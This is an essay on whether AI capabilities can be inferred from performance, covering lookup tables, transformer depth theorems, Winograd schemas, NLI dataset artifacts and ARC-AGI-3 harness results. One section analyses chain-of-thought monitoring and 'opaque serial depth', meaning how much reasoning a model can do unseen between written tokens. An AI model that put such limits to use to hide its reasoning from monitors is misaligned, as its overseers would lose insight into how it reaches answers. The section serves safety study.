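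Cheng (2024), in *Transcendental Epistemology*, takes the other option and argues that the key premise of a transcendental argument is necessary but not a priori. The usual comparison is with water, which on a common view could not have been anything but H₂O, even though chemists had to discover this. If Cheng is right, claims about what action requires were always open to medical evidence. Actual patients may also be the best way to draw attention to possibilities that philosophers could imagine but easily overlook, such as a man who steers his legs by watching them.

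### Two ways to claim less

Most defenders of transcendental arguments have responded to Stroud by weakening the conclusion. The conclusion of a modest transcendental argument is only about what we must believe, or how things must appear to us. Stroud himself thought such arguments had some value. If nobody can think without believing in lasting objects, then nobody can consistently deny that there are any, because the denial is itself a thought and so requires that belief. Schüz compares the denial to saying "I believe that it is raining and it is not raining". Both halves could be true, but nobody can sensibly assert them together.

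Stroud admitted that this might not be much comfort, since a belief we can't give up may still be false. Körner's problem also recurs, because even if we can show that a belief is indispensable for creatures like us, it is much harder to show that no thinker could do without it.

In an earlier book Stern used modest arguments against a less demanding sceptic, who says we don't have even fallible reasons for believing in other minds. This sceptic thinks we are generalising from a single case, our own. Stern replies that we could not have become self-conscious unless other people had *appeared* to us as having minds. If so, our belief in other minds rests on how we experience people rather than on a poor generalisation, although it could still be mistaken.

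In ethics, a modest conclusion may be enough. Christine Korsgaard argues that you can't make a rational choice without valuing yourself. If you eat a piece of cake because it would be good for you, you must think that you matter, or its being good for you would be no reason to eat it. Stroud has little to object to, because the conclusion is about what you must regard as valuable. But "valuing yourself" is too vague. Satan could use the simplest version of the argument to conclude that his devilish nature is valuable, so the conclusion has to be that you must value yourself as a rational agent.

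The second way to claim less is to argue that the condition is the best explanation of the accepted fact, by listing the candidate explanations and giving reasons to prefer one. This may be closer to what Kant had in mind, since Cheng notes that Kant used "Deduktion" in a legal sense, for the justification of a claim. This approach avoids having to rule out every possible alternative, but it makes a transcendental argument much like any other inference from evidence, and a determined sceptic can reject it.

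A best-explanation argument also can't show that its explanation is the only possible one. Rain may be the best explanation for a wet street, but the street could also be wet because someone washed it. Similarly, even if having C is the best explanation of how a system achieved O, a system without C might still be able to achieve O.

### From minds to machines

In a 2024 article, the philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi applied a transcendental argument directly to language models. She argued that these models produce real language by synthesis, or combining many separate representations into a whole. She concluded that a model must itself be a kind of unity that structures what it combines, as Kant thought a mind must be. On her account, the result is an internal "world" of relations between words, which has its own coherence but doesn't refer to the world outside. Fazi doesn't claim that the model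 has a self or is conscious.

Denson, in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, identifies this as a transcendental argument in Kant's style and disputes two parts of it. He agrees that language models produce real language by synthesis, but he doubts that synthesis needs the unity Fazi describes. When someone walks around a tree, their views of it come together gradually, before they reflect on them as a subject. Denson suggests that this better describes how a language model works. Like Körner's objection, this offers another way to get the same outcome.

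Denson also rejects the separate world. Following Davidson, he argues that we could not recognise something as language unless we could understand most of it as being about the same things we talk about. When people say that a chatbot has "hallucinated" a fact, they are judging its output against a world they assume it shares with them.

Fazi, in *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, accepts the label "transcendental" and replies that hallucinations are errors only to the human reader, since the model is just continuing the text in a probable way. In effect, she uses the substitution objection against Denson, because people can notice mistakes if they themselves treat the text as being about their world. Her own necessity claim is harder to assess. She says that the unity in question is "that of a structure, not of a self", but any working network has parts that affect one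 another in an organised way. The claim is nearly trivial if that is enough for unity. Otherwise, someone needs to describe a network that would lack it.

Most necessity claims about machines are less ambitious than the transcendental arguments Stroud criticized, and his objection applies to them only by analogy. He questioned inferences from a mind to the world outside it, whereas someone who argues that a robot must have a map is drawing a conclusion about the robot and doesn't need to prove that its surroundings exist. But when someone claims that a system must have C, it is still useful to ask whether something less than C would be enough. One way to do this is to replace the claim with "it must have something that performs C's function on this task".

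Suppose a warehouse robot always finds its way back to its charger, and someone concludes that it must have a map of the warehouse. A line painted on the floor would do the map's work on this task, and so would a radio beacon on the charger. Unlike the sceptic's lifelong dream, which would feel the same from the inside as real life, these alternatives are easy to test for. If someone paints over the line or switches off the beacon, a robot that has a map will still get home. (Other substitutes, such as a table of instructions for every possible situation, may be possible in principle but too large to build, and whether they count depends on how strong a "must" the person meant.)

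The replacement is also trivial if "C's work" just means producing the outcome, so one has to say what the work is. For the robot, it is supplying the direction of the charger from wherever the robot is. For Waterman, it was supplying the position of his limbs. A philosopher who had described the requirement that way would have had no reason to think that only sensation could meet it.

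## What kind of "must" is being claimed

A table of instructions for every possible situation would get a warehouse robot to its charger without a map, but nobody could build one. Whether that table refutes "the robot must have a map" depends on what the speaker means by "must". There are at least six possibilities, from strongest to weakest:

1. The claim is true by definition, as when "able to add" just means giving correct sums.
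2. A mathematical proof rules out exceptions, as it does for the claim that the lowest digit must be able to affect the highest.
3. Exceptions are conceivable, but physical limits on memory, energy or time prevent anyone from building one.
4. No system with a certain architecture (the way designers arrange a system's parts) is an exception, though other systems might be.
5. The architecture allows exceptions, but a certain training process never produces one.
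6. Nobody knows of an exception.

Definitions and proofs hold in every possible situation, and Kant needed a "must" that strong. Claims with a weaker basis cover fewer systems. Line 2 of the argument was ∀x (O(x) → C(x)), but a claim about one architecture is only ∀x ((D(x) ∧ O(x)) → C(x)), where D means "has that architecture". The argument then needs an extra premise, that the system in question has that architecture, and outsiders may be unable to check this if the developer keeps the design secret.

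### A machine that looks everything up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that shows how little a proof can establish about the inside of a system from its behaviour. He was arguing against the view that being intelligent is just being able to reply sensibly to whatever somebody types. Suppose a test lasts an hour. People can type only finitely many different conversations in that time, so a huge team could in principle list every one in which one side's replies are always sensible. The machine stores this list. When the tester types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. It repeats this after each of the tester's sentences, choosing from the conversations that begin with everything typed so far, until the hour is up.

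Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers had thought of every clever reply. *Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes his reasoning, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence.

A lookup table can produce any behaviour of limited length with a finite number of possible inputs, whether or not the result counts as intelligence. The table pairs each input with an acceptable response. So with unlimited memory, hardly any internal process is necessary. The machine has to read its input, find the right entry and copy out the response, but it doesn't have to plan or reason.

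The table would be enormous. Using 26 letters and a space, there are 27¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴³¹, possible messages of 1,000 characters. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most of the messages are gibberish, but even if only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ made sense, there would still be about 10⁴³¹ meaningful ones. Block considers a similar count for an hour's conversation, arbitrarily assuming that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and that a test needs about 100 such sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings.

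Block replied that his machine only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence. That seems right, but it means the machine refutes only the strongest kinds of "must" and leaves open whether physical limits make some internal process necessary.

The answer depends on the task. A table of all 10²⁰ sums of two ten-digit numbers would take about 1.1 × 10²¹ characters, enough to fill about a billion one-terabyte drives. This would be an absurd way to add, but it is physically possible.

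### What a size limit requires

Suppose the machine has to fit into one terabyte, about 8 × 10¹² bits, and still reply sensibly to every 1,000-character message. It can't have a separate entry for each message. If every reply depends on at least one stored bit, each bit has to contribute to more than 10¹⁴¹⁸ replies on average. So the machine must compress, which means producing its replies from a far smaller store of material that it reuses.

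This is a substantive claim, since Block's machine doesn't compress in this way, but it doesn't identify any particular capacity. The reusable material might be rules of grammar and facts about the world. With a more generous size limit, it could also be a description of every particle in somebody's body and equations for how the particles move, as in another of Block's examples. The machine would calculate what that person's fingers would type. Block doesn't think this machine would be intelligent either, although it needs no table that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. To conclude that a small machine must reason, one would have to show that the replies can't be compressed enough without reasoning.

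A size limit is also a condition on a system's internals, not its behaviour. Block made this point about a proposal to define intelligence as the ability to reply sensibly without methods whose resource requirements grow exponentially. He replied that accepting this definition means accepting his main claim, because the definition puts a condition on what happens inside the machine.

The argument for compression also assumed sensible replies to every possible message, but any tester sends only a tiny fraction of them. Block suggests that a modest table and some conversational tricks might do as well as most people, who get bored in long tests and stop paying attention.

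### Transformers with a fixed number of layers

A model's architecture can make something necessary even when physics does not. Transformers are the best-studied case. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which can combine information from different tokens. The number of layers is the transformer's depth, which designers normally fix when they build it. A longer input increases the parallel computation in each layer but not the number of layers. A model can get around this limit with a chain of thought, writing out intermediate steps and reading them back, so that each written token gives it another pass through the layers.

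Imagine five cups in a row and a list of instructions, each of which rearranges the cups. The task is to say where every cup ends up. Researchers use a version with the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce. There is a strong argument that no transformer of fixed depth can do this for lists of every length:

1. Anything a fixed-depth transformer can compute, a simple kind of circuit can compute too. These circuits also have fixed depth, and their gates can take a majority vote over any number of inputs. The problems they can solve form a class called TC⁰.
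2. The cup task is among the hardest problems in a class called NC¹, whose circuits have two-input gates and can get deeper in proportion to the logarithm of the input length.
3. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, the cup task is therefore outside TC⁰, and no fixed-depth transformer can do it.

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that the first step holds even if the network's width (roughly, how many numbers it uses to represent each token) grows as any polynomial in the length of the input. The paper also shows that it holds if the model writes a chain of thought whose length grows only with the logarithm of the input length. But a longer chain is enough. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that with T written steps, a fixed-depth transformer can do whatever a circuit with T gates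 can, and for the cup task T only has to grow in proportion to the length of the list. So a transformer of polynomial width that handles lists of every length must either get deeper as the lists get longer or write out more than a logarithmic number of steps.

Most researchers assume that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, but nobody has proved it, so this "must" depends on that assumption. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved a limit without this assumption. Their task has L steps, each a lookup that uses the result of the previous step. A transformer with L layers fails on long enough inputs unless its size grows with the input, but a much smaller one with L + 1 layers can succeed. *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (2026) has since proved a similar limit for a more general version of the task.

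All these results are about inputs that get longer without limit. For any fixed length there are only finitely many inputs, and a wide enough network could memorise the answers, much as Block's machine does. The inputs may also have to be very long before a result applies. Chen and colleagues' theorem excludes a two-layer network only if the product of its number of attention heads, the size of each head and the bits of precision is at most the 256th root of the input length. For one head of size 64 with 16-bit numbers, the product is 1,024, so the theorem applies only once the input has 1,024²⁵⁶ tokens, or about 10⁷⁷⁰. A sharper proof might reduce this figure, but the current one gives no reason to expect that network to fail on any input that could exist.

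### Tracking the cups without following them

A system doesn't have to follow the instructions one at a time, as Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) prove in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*. A network can combine the first instruction with the second into a single rearrangement while combining the third with the fourth, and so on, all at the same time. It can then combine the results in pairs, and repeat. Eight instructions take three rounds, and 1,024 take ten. Most of the intermediate results describe what a stretch of instructions would do to the cups from any starting position, rather than where the cups are at a given moment.

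Some tasks need only one layer. For example, a network can work out whether a light is on after many presses of its switch by counting the presses and checking whether the total is odd. Liu and colleagues also trained networks of up to 16 layers on 19 tracking tasks with 100 steps each. The best run on each task was over 99% accurate, so these networks can't have been taking one step per layer.

Merrill and Sabharwal calculated that 4⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 5 layers are enough for the pairing method to handle lists of up to *n* instructions, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. That comes to 29 layers for 64 instructions and 77 for 262,144. Meta's LLaMA 3.1 70B has 80 layers. The theorem about fixed depth is probably true, but it doesn't show that a model of that depth must write anything down to track a few thousand instructions.

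### Must a model think out loud?

For safety, people read models' chains of thought to check how the models reached an answer. That check is more reliable if a model can't solve hard problems without writing out its reasoning. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives a way to calculate how much a model can do without writing anything out. Opaque serial depth is, roughly, the longest chain of simple operations that a model can carry out between one readable token and the next. The paper's upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models range from 4,490 operations for the smallest model to 11,662 for the largest. The definition has to limit circuit size, because otherwise a giant lookup table could make a long computation look shallow.

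A model must use the written text to complete any task that needs a longer chain of operations than this. But it can do a good deal of unwritten work in several thousand operations, and the cup task shows that a problem may need far fewer sequential steps than it seems to.

The necessity also disappears if developers change the architecture. In a recurrent network, which carries a hidden state from each token to the next, the opaque depth grows with the length of the text. Opaque depth has no limit if a model has a permanent memory that nobody can read. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) finds that depth has grown slowly across openly released models, but that designs which reason in hidden states could increase it greatly. It quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is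 within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Anyone outside OpenAI who argues that Astra must write out its reasoning is relying on that statement.

The claim that a model must write something is also weaker than the claim that it must write something people can follow. Under Sheffield and colleagues' measure, a chain of thought counts as an interpretable bottleneck even if ordinary training has made it illegible in practice.

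### What training can reach

The pairing method proves that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. To test this, Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on 100 million lists of instructions for rearranging cups and measured the longest list each network could handle with at least 95% accuracy. According to the line they fitted, a network of width 512 can handle about 23 instructions with 6 layers and about 310 with 24. Doubling the width of the six-layer network adds only about seven instructions.

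*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) suggests, based on these experiments, that depth may have to grow logarithmically for transformers to *learn* such tasks. That requirement would depend on the training process, so it is easier to overturn than a theorem. The fitted line comes from one task and one training recipe, and a better recipe might change the fit.

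There are also theorems about learning, including one by Kraus and colleagues reported in *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026). A transformer with a chain of thought can carry out any computation if someone sets its weights by hand. But in their mathematical model of learning, such a transformer can't learn a problem outside TC⁰ in a way that extends to every length. If the usual assumption holds, the cup task is one of these problems. There could therefore be weights that solve the task at every length but that a transformer can't learn from shorter lists. How far this applies to commercial models depends on how closely their training resembles the mathematical model.

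*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports that existing results about what an architecture can express don't account for which tracking problems transformers learn to solve on inputs longer than those they were trained on.

### When nobody knows of another way

Most necessity claims about AI systems have no theorem behind them. Somebody has thought about how a system could achieve O, and every way they came up with uses C. It is better to treat such a claim as a matter of probability. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the system has C once it has achieved O:

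P(C | O) = P(O | C) P(C) / [P(O | C) P(C) + P(O | not C) P(not C)]

Suppose that before the test there is a 0.3 chance that the system has C, and that a system with C would succeed with probability 0.9. The result then depends on how likely a system *without* C would be to succeed:

| P(O without C) | P(C) after success |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 0.79 |
| 0.01 | 0.97 |
| 0 | 1 |

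The last row is the original deductive argument, in which nothing achieves O without C. In the first row, the success is no evidence that the system has C. Showing that C is excellent for achieving O makes little difference. Even if a system with C were certain to succeed, the 0.56 in the second row would rise only to 0.59. The argument depends almost entirely on showing that the alternatives are improbable, although people who make these arguments often spend their time explaining how useful C would be.

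The earlier addition example shows how to do this. Let C be the ability to pass a carry all the way from the lowest digit to the highest, and suppose the only alternative is the three-column system, which has a 73% chance of a perfect score on 100 random sums. If the probability of C starts at 0.3, a perfect score raises it only to 0.37, even if a system with C never makes a mistake. A correct answer to 9999999999 + 1, which the three-column system always gets wrong, would raise it to 1.

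Real cases are harder because nobody has a complete list of alternatives. P(O without C) has to account for methods nobody has thought of, a problem Körner raised in his objection to Kant. Someone who had never seen the pairing method might have put the chance of tracking 100 rearrangements in fewer than 100 steps close to zero. An estimate of 0.01 is credible only if people have looked hard for other methods and designed the test so that the ones they found would fail.

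P(O without C) also matters when someone uses the argument to rule out a danger, because it is the chance that a system without the capacity does the harmful thing anyway. If it is 0.3, proving that the capacity is missing would still leave a 30% chance that the system does the harmful thing.

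## Tests that were thought to require understanding

AI researchers have several times underestimated how likely a system was to pass a test without the capacity the test was meant to detect. These tests included chess, pronoun puzzles and questions about whether one sentence follows from another. In each case, somebody had reasonably argued that a machine could succeed only by understanding something.

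### Chess

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who were writing one of the first chess programs, suggested that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. Douglas Hofstadter speculated in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat everyone (quoted in Davis, *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*). He thought a program that could beat everyone would have general intelligence, and might tell you that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

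This claim was substantive because it described a capacity without mentioning chess, and people could test its prediction that the winning program would be able to hold a conversation. It was also false. IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, mostly by searching. According to The Dish's *An Architect of A.I* (2013), the program went through each legal move, the opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on for six or more steps. It then scored the resulting positions and played the move that led to the best one. It could evaluate up to 330 million positions a second.

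Davis wrote his review after an earlier match, which Kasparov won. He noted that Deep Blue could not say what checkmate is, or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. Davis thought the program had thoroughly disproved Hofstadter's prediction, but that Hofstadter was still right in a deeper sense, because Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game, working out where the machine was weak and exploiting it. Davis added that this point would hold even if Kasparov later lost, since a reasoner who can think abstractly is far more adaptable than one who can't. That is probably true, but it concerns the benefits of abstract thinking, and Hofstadter's prediction was about what winning requires.

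In Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, Hofstadter responds to Deep Blue's good chess with "so what?" and asks whether we learn anything from it about how Kasparov sees a chessboard. If his original claim had been true, we would have learned a great deal about thinking from a winning program, but we learned less from Deep Blue because it won in a way that people can't.

### The trophy and the suitcase

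In the sentence "The trophy won't go into the suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy. Changing "big" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed testing programs on pairs of sentences like this, which he called Winograd schemas after Terry Winograd, who had published an example in 1972. The tester picks one sentence from each pair at random, and the program has to work out what the pronoun refers to.

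Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, considered several claims about a program that passes:

- It is very probably thinking, in the full sense that we usually reserve for people.
- It is very probably behaving in a way that we would say shows thinking in people.
- It will need commonsense knowledge about space, time, emotions, social life and much else.

They preferred to defend the second claim over the first because it avoids an argument about what thinking is. But it gives little information about the machine, because if people answer these questions by thinking, then correct answers are behaviour that shows thinking in people, whatever produced them. The claim about commonsense knowledge is the substantive one, and it is why the test attracted so much interest.

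A program that ignores the word that changes within each pair, such as one that always picks the nearest noun, will get one sentence right and the other wrong, so it will average exactly 50%. So, much as in the proof about carries, a program that reliably beats 50% must be using the changed word. However, this doesn't prove that the program knows anything about trophies.

Levesque and colleagues needed another argument to reach that conclusion. They said it was "wildly implausible" that statistics about words could solve their harder examples, and that using what we know was the only explanation of how *we* solve them. They looked for shortcuts and rejected pairs that allowed them, but they could only exclude the shortcuts they thought of. They rejected a pair about women who stopped taking some pills because "they" were pregnant or carcinogenic, since only women can be pregnant and only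 pills can be carcinogenic. They also rejected a pair about a racecar, because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.

For several years the Winograd Schema Challenge looked as hard as its designers had hoped. At the only competition, in 2016, the best of six programs got 58% on a set of similar pronoun problems. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reports that the first system to beat chance on the original set, in 2018, scored 57.1%. Language models trained on huge amounts of text then did much better. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) gives scores of 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November, compared with about 95% for people.

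Some of the questions were easier than intended. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired, which is easy to resolve because people talk about repairing roofs much more than repairing trees. Researchers found 37 such sentences among the 273 in the standard set. These sentences can't fully explain the models' high scores, because a program that solved all 37 and guessed the rest would average only about 57%. According to Kocijan and colleagues, another team blamed the high scores on lax scoring, other leftover clues and knowledge that had leaked in from the training data. When that team corrected for these problems, the models' scores dropped significantly.

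Davis and Morgenstern, who had helped to design the test, conclude with their co-authors in the 2022 paper that "it was a mistake to assume" that resolving pronouns requires commonsense knowledge and the ability to reason with it. Hofstadter had warned Davis in a 2011 email that the challenge would produce ultra-clever brute-force methods and no understanding. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, had predicted that a smart graduate student would solve it, and Vid Kocijan, the paper's first author, was a graduate student when he built the first system that did much better than chance.

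Refuting the claim that the test requires common sense takes a system that passes the test and lacks common sense, and the 90.1% result shows only that a system passed. As evidence that such systems lack common sense, Kocijan and colleagues point out that language models often gave nonsensical answers elsewhere, and often could not pick the right explanation for an answer they had got right. But they also allow that a model might "know" that small objects fit better in large containers when it is resolving a pronoun, and be unable to use this for anything else. So they have good evidence against the claim that a program needs common sense it can apply to many tasks. They have much less evidence against the weaker claim that it needs some information about sizes and containers, which becomes trivial if "information" means whatever makes the program pick the right noun. Their evidence is also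 about models from 2022 and earlier, so it does not show how much common sense newer models have.

The paper argues convincingly that the designers made this mistake because they knew how people solve the puzzles and assumed that a computer would have to solve them the same way. They had evidence for a necessity claim about one architecture, the human brain, and applied it to all architectures.

### Answering with half the question missing

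Levesque and colleagues designed their test partly as an improvement on an older task, now called natural language inference. A program receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to say whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). Levesque and colleagues thought this task too easy to show human-level intelligence, but they wrote that getting some of the examples right clearly required some thought. It seems obvious that a program would at least have to read both sentences.

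In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) checked whether the premise was needed by training a simple text classifier to give the answer from the hypothesis alone. The classifier used only single words and pairs of neighbouring words. On SNLI, a large collection of these questions, it was right 67.0% of the time, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 34.3%. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a more varied collection, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, against about 35% for the most common answer.

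The clues came from how people had written the questions. Crowd workers read a premise and wrote one sentence that had to be true, one that might be true and one that had to be false. To save effort, they fell into habits. For the false sentence, they often added a word like "nobody" or "never", or wrote about someone sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. For the true one, they used a more general word, such as "animal" instead of "dog". For the one that might be true, they added a purpose, such as "to catch a stick". Mentioning a cat was also a sign that a sentence was false, apparently because so many of the premises described photographs of dogs.

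The individual questions are still sound. "There are animals outdoors" does follow from "Two dogs are running through a field", and someone who answers correctly may well have reasoned from one to the other. The clues are a problem only because they make P(O without C), the chance of success without the capacity, much higher than expected.

Removing the premise from SNLI questions directly measures how well a system can score without it, which helps in interpreting the scores of better systems. The strongest of three models that Gururangan and colleagues retested got 86.5% on SNLI. It scored 93.4% on the questions that a classifier without the premise had answered correctly and 72.7% on the rest. The researchers concluded that such models relied heavily on clues in the hypothesis, which seems right. But 72.7% is about twice what guessing would give, so the model was probably using the premise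 as well.

But a model can use the premise without reasoning about it. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models were following the crude rule of answering "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. This rule gives the right answer when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge". It gives the same answer, wrongly, when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge". Still, among the MultiNLI training examples to which the rule applies, it gives the right answer for 2,158 and the wrong answer for 261, so a model that followed it would be right on 89% of them.

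They built a test called HANS to find out. It covers this rule and two narrower versions of it, with 10,000 sentence pairs for each. The rule gives the right answer for only half of the pairs. They tested four models that had been trained on MultiNLI and had scored well on its own test, including BERT, then one of the best models available. On HANS, the models were almost always right when the rule was right, but they mostly scored below 10% when it was wrong. Guessing would have scored 50%.

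A score near zero is more informative than a score of 50% would have been. A model that had learned nothing relevant would get about half of the questions right by chance. Getting nearly all of them wrong requires systematic behavior, and the rule predicts exactly these mistakes.

Even so, HANS doesn't show that BERT was incapable of telling who did what to whom. BERT got 0% on questions like whether "The judge called the lawyer" entails "The lawyer called the judge". But McCoy and colleagues note that it did well on another grammatical task that requires telling subjects from objects. BERT probably had the information, and its training on inference rarely required it. When McCoy and colleagues added examples like those in HANS to the training data, BERT made fewer of these errors.

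*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers can also do well using only the hypothesis when language models write the questions. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reported that words like "not" and "nobody" still predicted contradictions in SNLI.

### ARC-AGI and the question of the harness

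François Chollet, who introduced the first ARC test in 2019, wanted to avoid this kind of problem. He argued that skill at a particular task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce as much of it as they like with enough training data. His tests therefore use unfamiliar puzzles that people find manageable. The puzzles are supposed to require fluid intelligence, the ability to work out something new rather than recall something learned.

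The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize, which runs the test, says in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that agents "must explore, infer goals, and build internal models" to plan effectively. People can solve all the games. A system's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with a human player.

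Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose very quickly in 2026. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gave 0.4% for GPT-5.5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same set of games. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It passes the game's state to the model, sends back the model's moves and determines what the model can remember between moves.

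With ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes that it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses long histories instead of losing them. The amount of reasoning that ARC Prize asked Astra to do made a large difference with one harness and almost none with the other:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
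|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, uses the 99.9% figure. Many people compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the older model's score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, which is still a large improvement.

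OpenAI's July experiment helps answer whether Astra itself can solve these games or can do so only with the right harness. Its engineers looked at why GPT-5.6 Sol was doing so badly and found that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game afresh each time. Retaining the reasoning and condensing old messages raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but the model and the games were the same in both runs.

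According to ARC Prize, the adapter lets a model reuse its own earlier work rather than giving it the solution. GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same help in OpenAI's experiment and still scored below 40%, although on a different set of games. It therefore seems fair to credit Astra with working out the rules, and the combination of Astra and its harness with remembering them for a whole game. A person who forgot their plan after every move would also do badly, even if they reasoned well.

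Other harnesses handle more of the task. ARC Prize also tested Astra in one called PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a maze solver and then added rules for combat and moving patrols. ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together, since the human testers had no such tools. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in the Strands harness, compared with the model's existing score of 30.16%. This is a company's claim about its own product, so it needs independent checking.

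The conclusion of a necessity argument applies to whatever achieved the outcome. If a model with a code interpreter achieved it, then the model with the code interpreter has the capacity, and the model alone might not. This is less of a limitation for someone who wants to know what a product can do, because people always use a model with some harness. They only have to check that the product's harness is similar to the one used in the test.

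The claim that a player must build a model of the game has held up so far, unlike Hofstadter's claim about chess. Astra's notes recorded objects, coordinates and rules in its own compact shorthand. In PRO-LONG, it also wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize concluded that Astra had met the test's requirement to build models of unfamiliar environments. As with Leela's look-ahead, though, this is evidence about only one successful system.

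ARC Prize does not call the result artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. One reason it gives is that the games are narrow, with fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the real world. The other is that it had already said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. But before the launch, its researchers wrongly expected that AI systems would continue to need more actions than people, even in games they could solve. With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful human on 96% of the levels.

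### Do critics keep moving the goalposts?

Some people are suspicious when critics say that a machine would need real understanding to pass a test and then, once a machine passes, say that the test never required understanding. If critics always do this, no result could change their minds.

If someone claims that passing a test requires C and a machine then passes, they can accept that the machine has C, deny that it really passed, or give up the claim. Giving up the claim is reasonable if they can show how the machine passed without C. Deep Blue's critics could do this because its engineers had written the search program. For natural language inference, Gururangan and colleagues built a classifier that worked when given only half of each question. But a critic whose only evidence against the claim is that a *machine* passed has assumed that machines can't have C.

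It also matters when the critic spoke up. Hofstadter doubted the Winograd test eight years before a program reached 90%, and ARC Prize set out the limits of ARC-AGI-3 at its launch, so neither changed position after seeing the results. The people who did change their minds were mostly the Winograd test's designers, and they admitted it. At a conference in 2012, Craig Boutilier had asked Morgenstern and her colleagues whether passing their challenge would be enough to convince them that a system was intelligent. Anyone proposing a new test could usefully answer the same question before seeing the results.

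A critic can still be too hard to satisfy. Millière and Buckner discuss an experiment in which GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-old children on questions about other people's false beliefs. Tomer Ullman made small changes to the questions that should not have mattered to anyone who understood them, and the model did much worse, which is a good objection. But Ullman also suggested that we should not jump to conclusions if a model succeeds on the changed questions, since tests designed for people depend on assumptions about how people think. He may be right, but a critic who says this should be able to name something else that would count as evidence, such as findings about the model's internal workings.

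The critics' opponents are right that the failure of a necessity claim shows only that a system can pass the test without the capacity, not that any particular system did. Deep Blue showed that a system can win at chess without being able to talk about poetry, but this was no evidence that Kasparov couldn't talk about it. Similarly, a classifier's 67% score when given only half of each question doesn't show whether a current language model, given both halves, works out what follows from what.

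Psychologists often excuse people's mistakes as lapses of memory or attention, and Millière and Buckner argue that a language model's mistakes might sometimes have similar causes. They add that such excuses need independent evidence, because without it an excuse could protect any theory from any result. OpenAI had that kind of evidence for GPT-5.6 Sol. It attributed the model's poor score to lost memory, and when it restored the memory, the score nearly tripled.

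## Must a capable agent have a model of its world?

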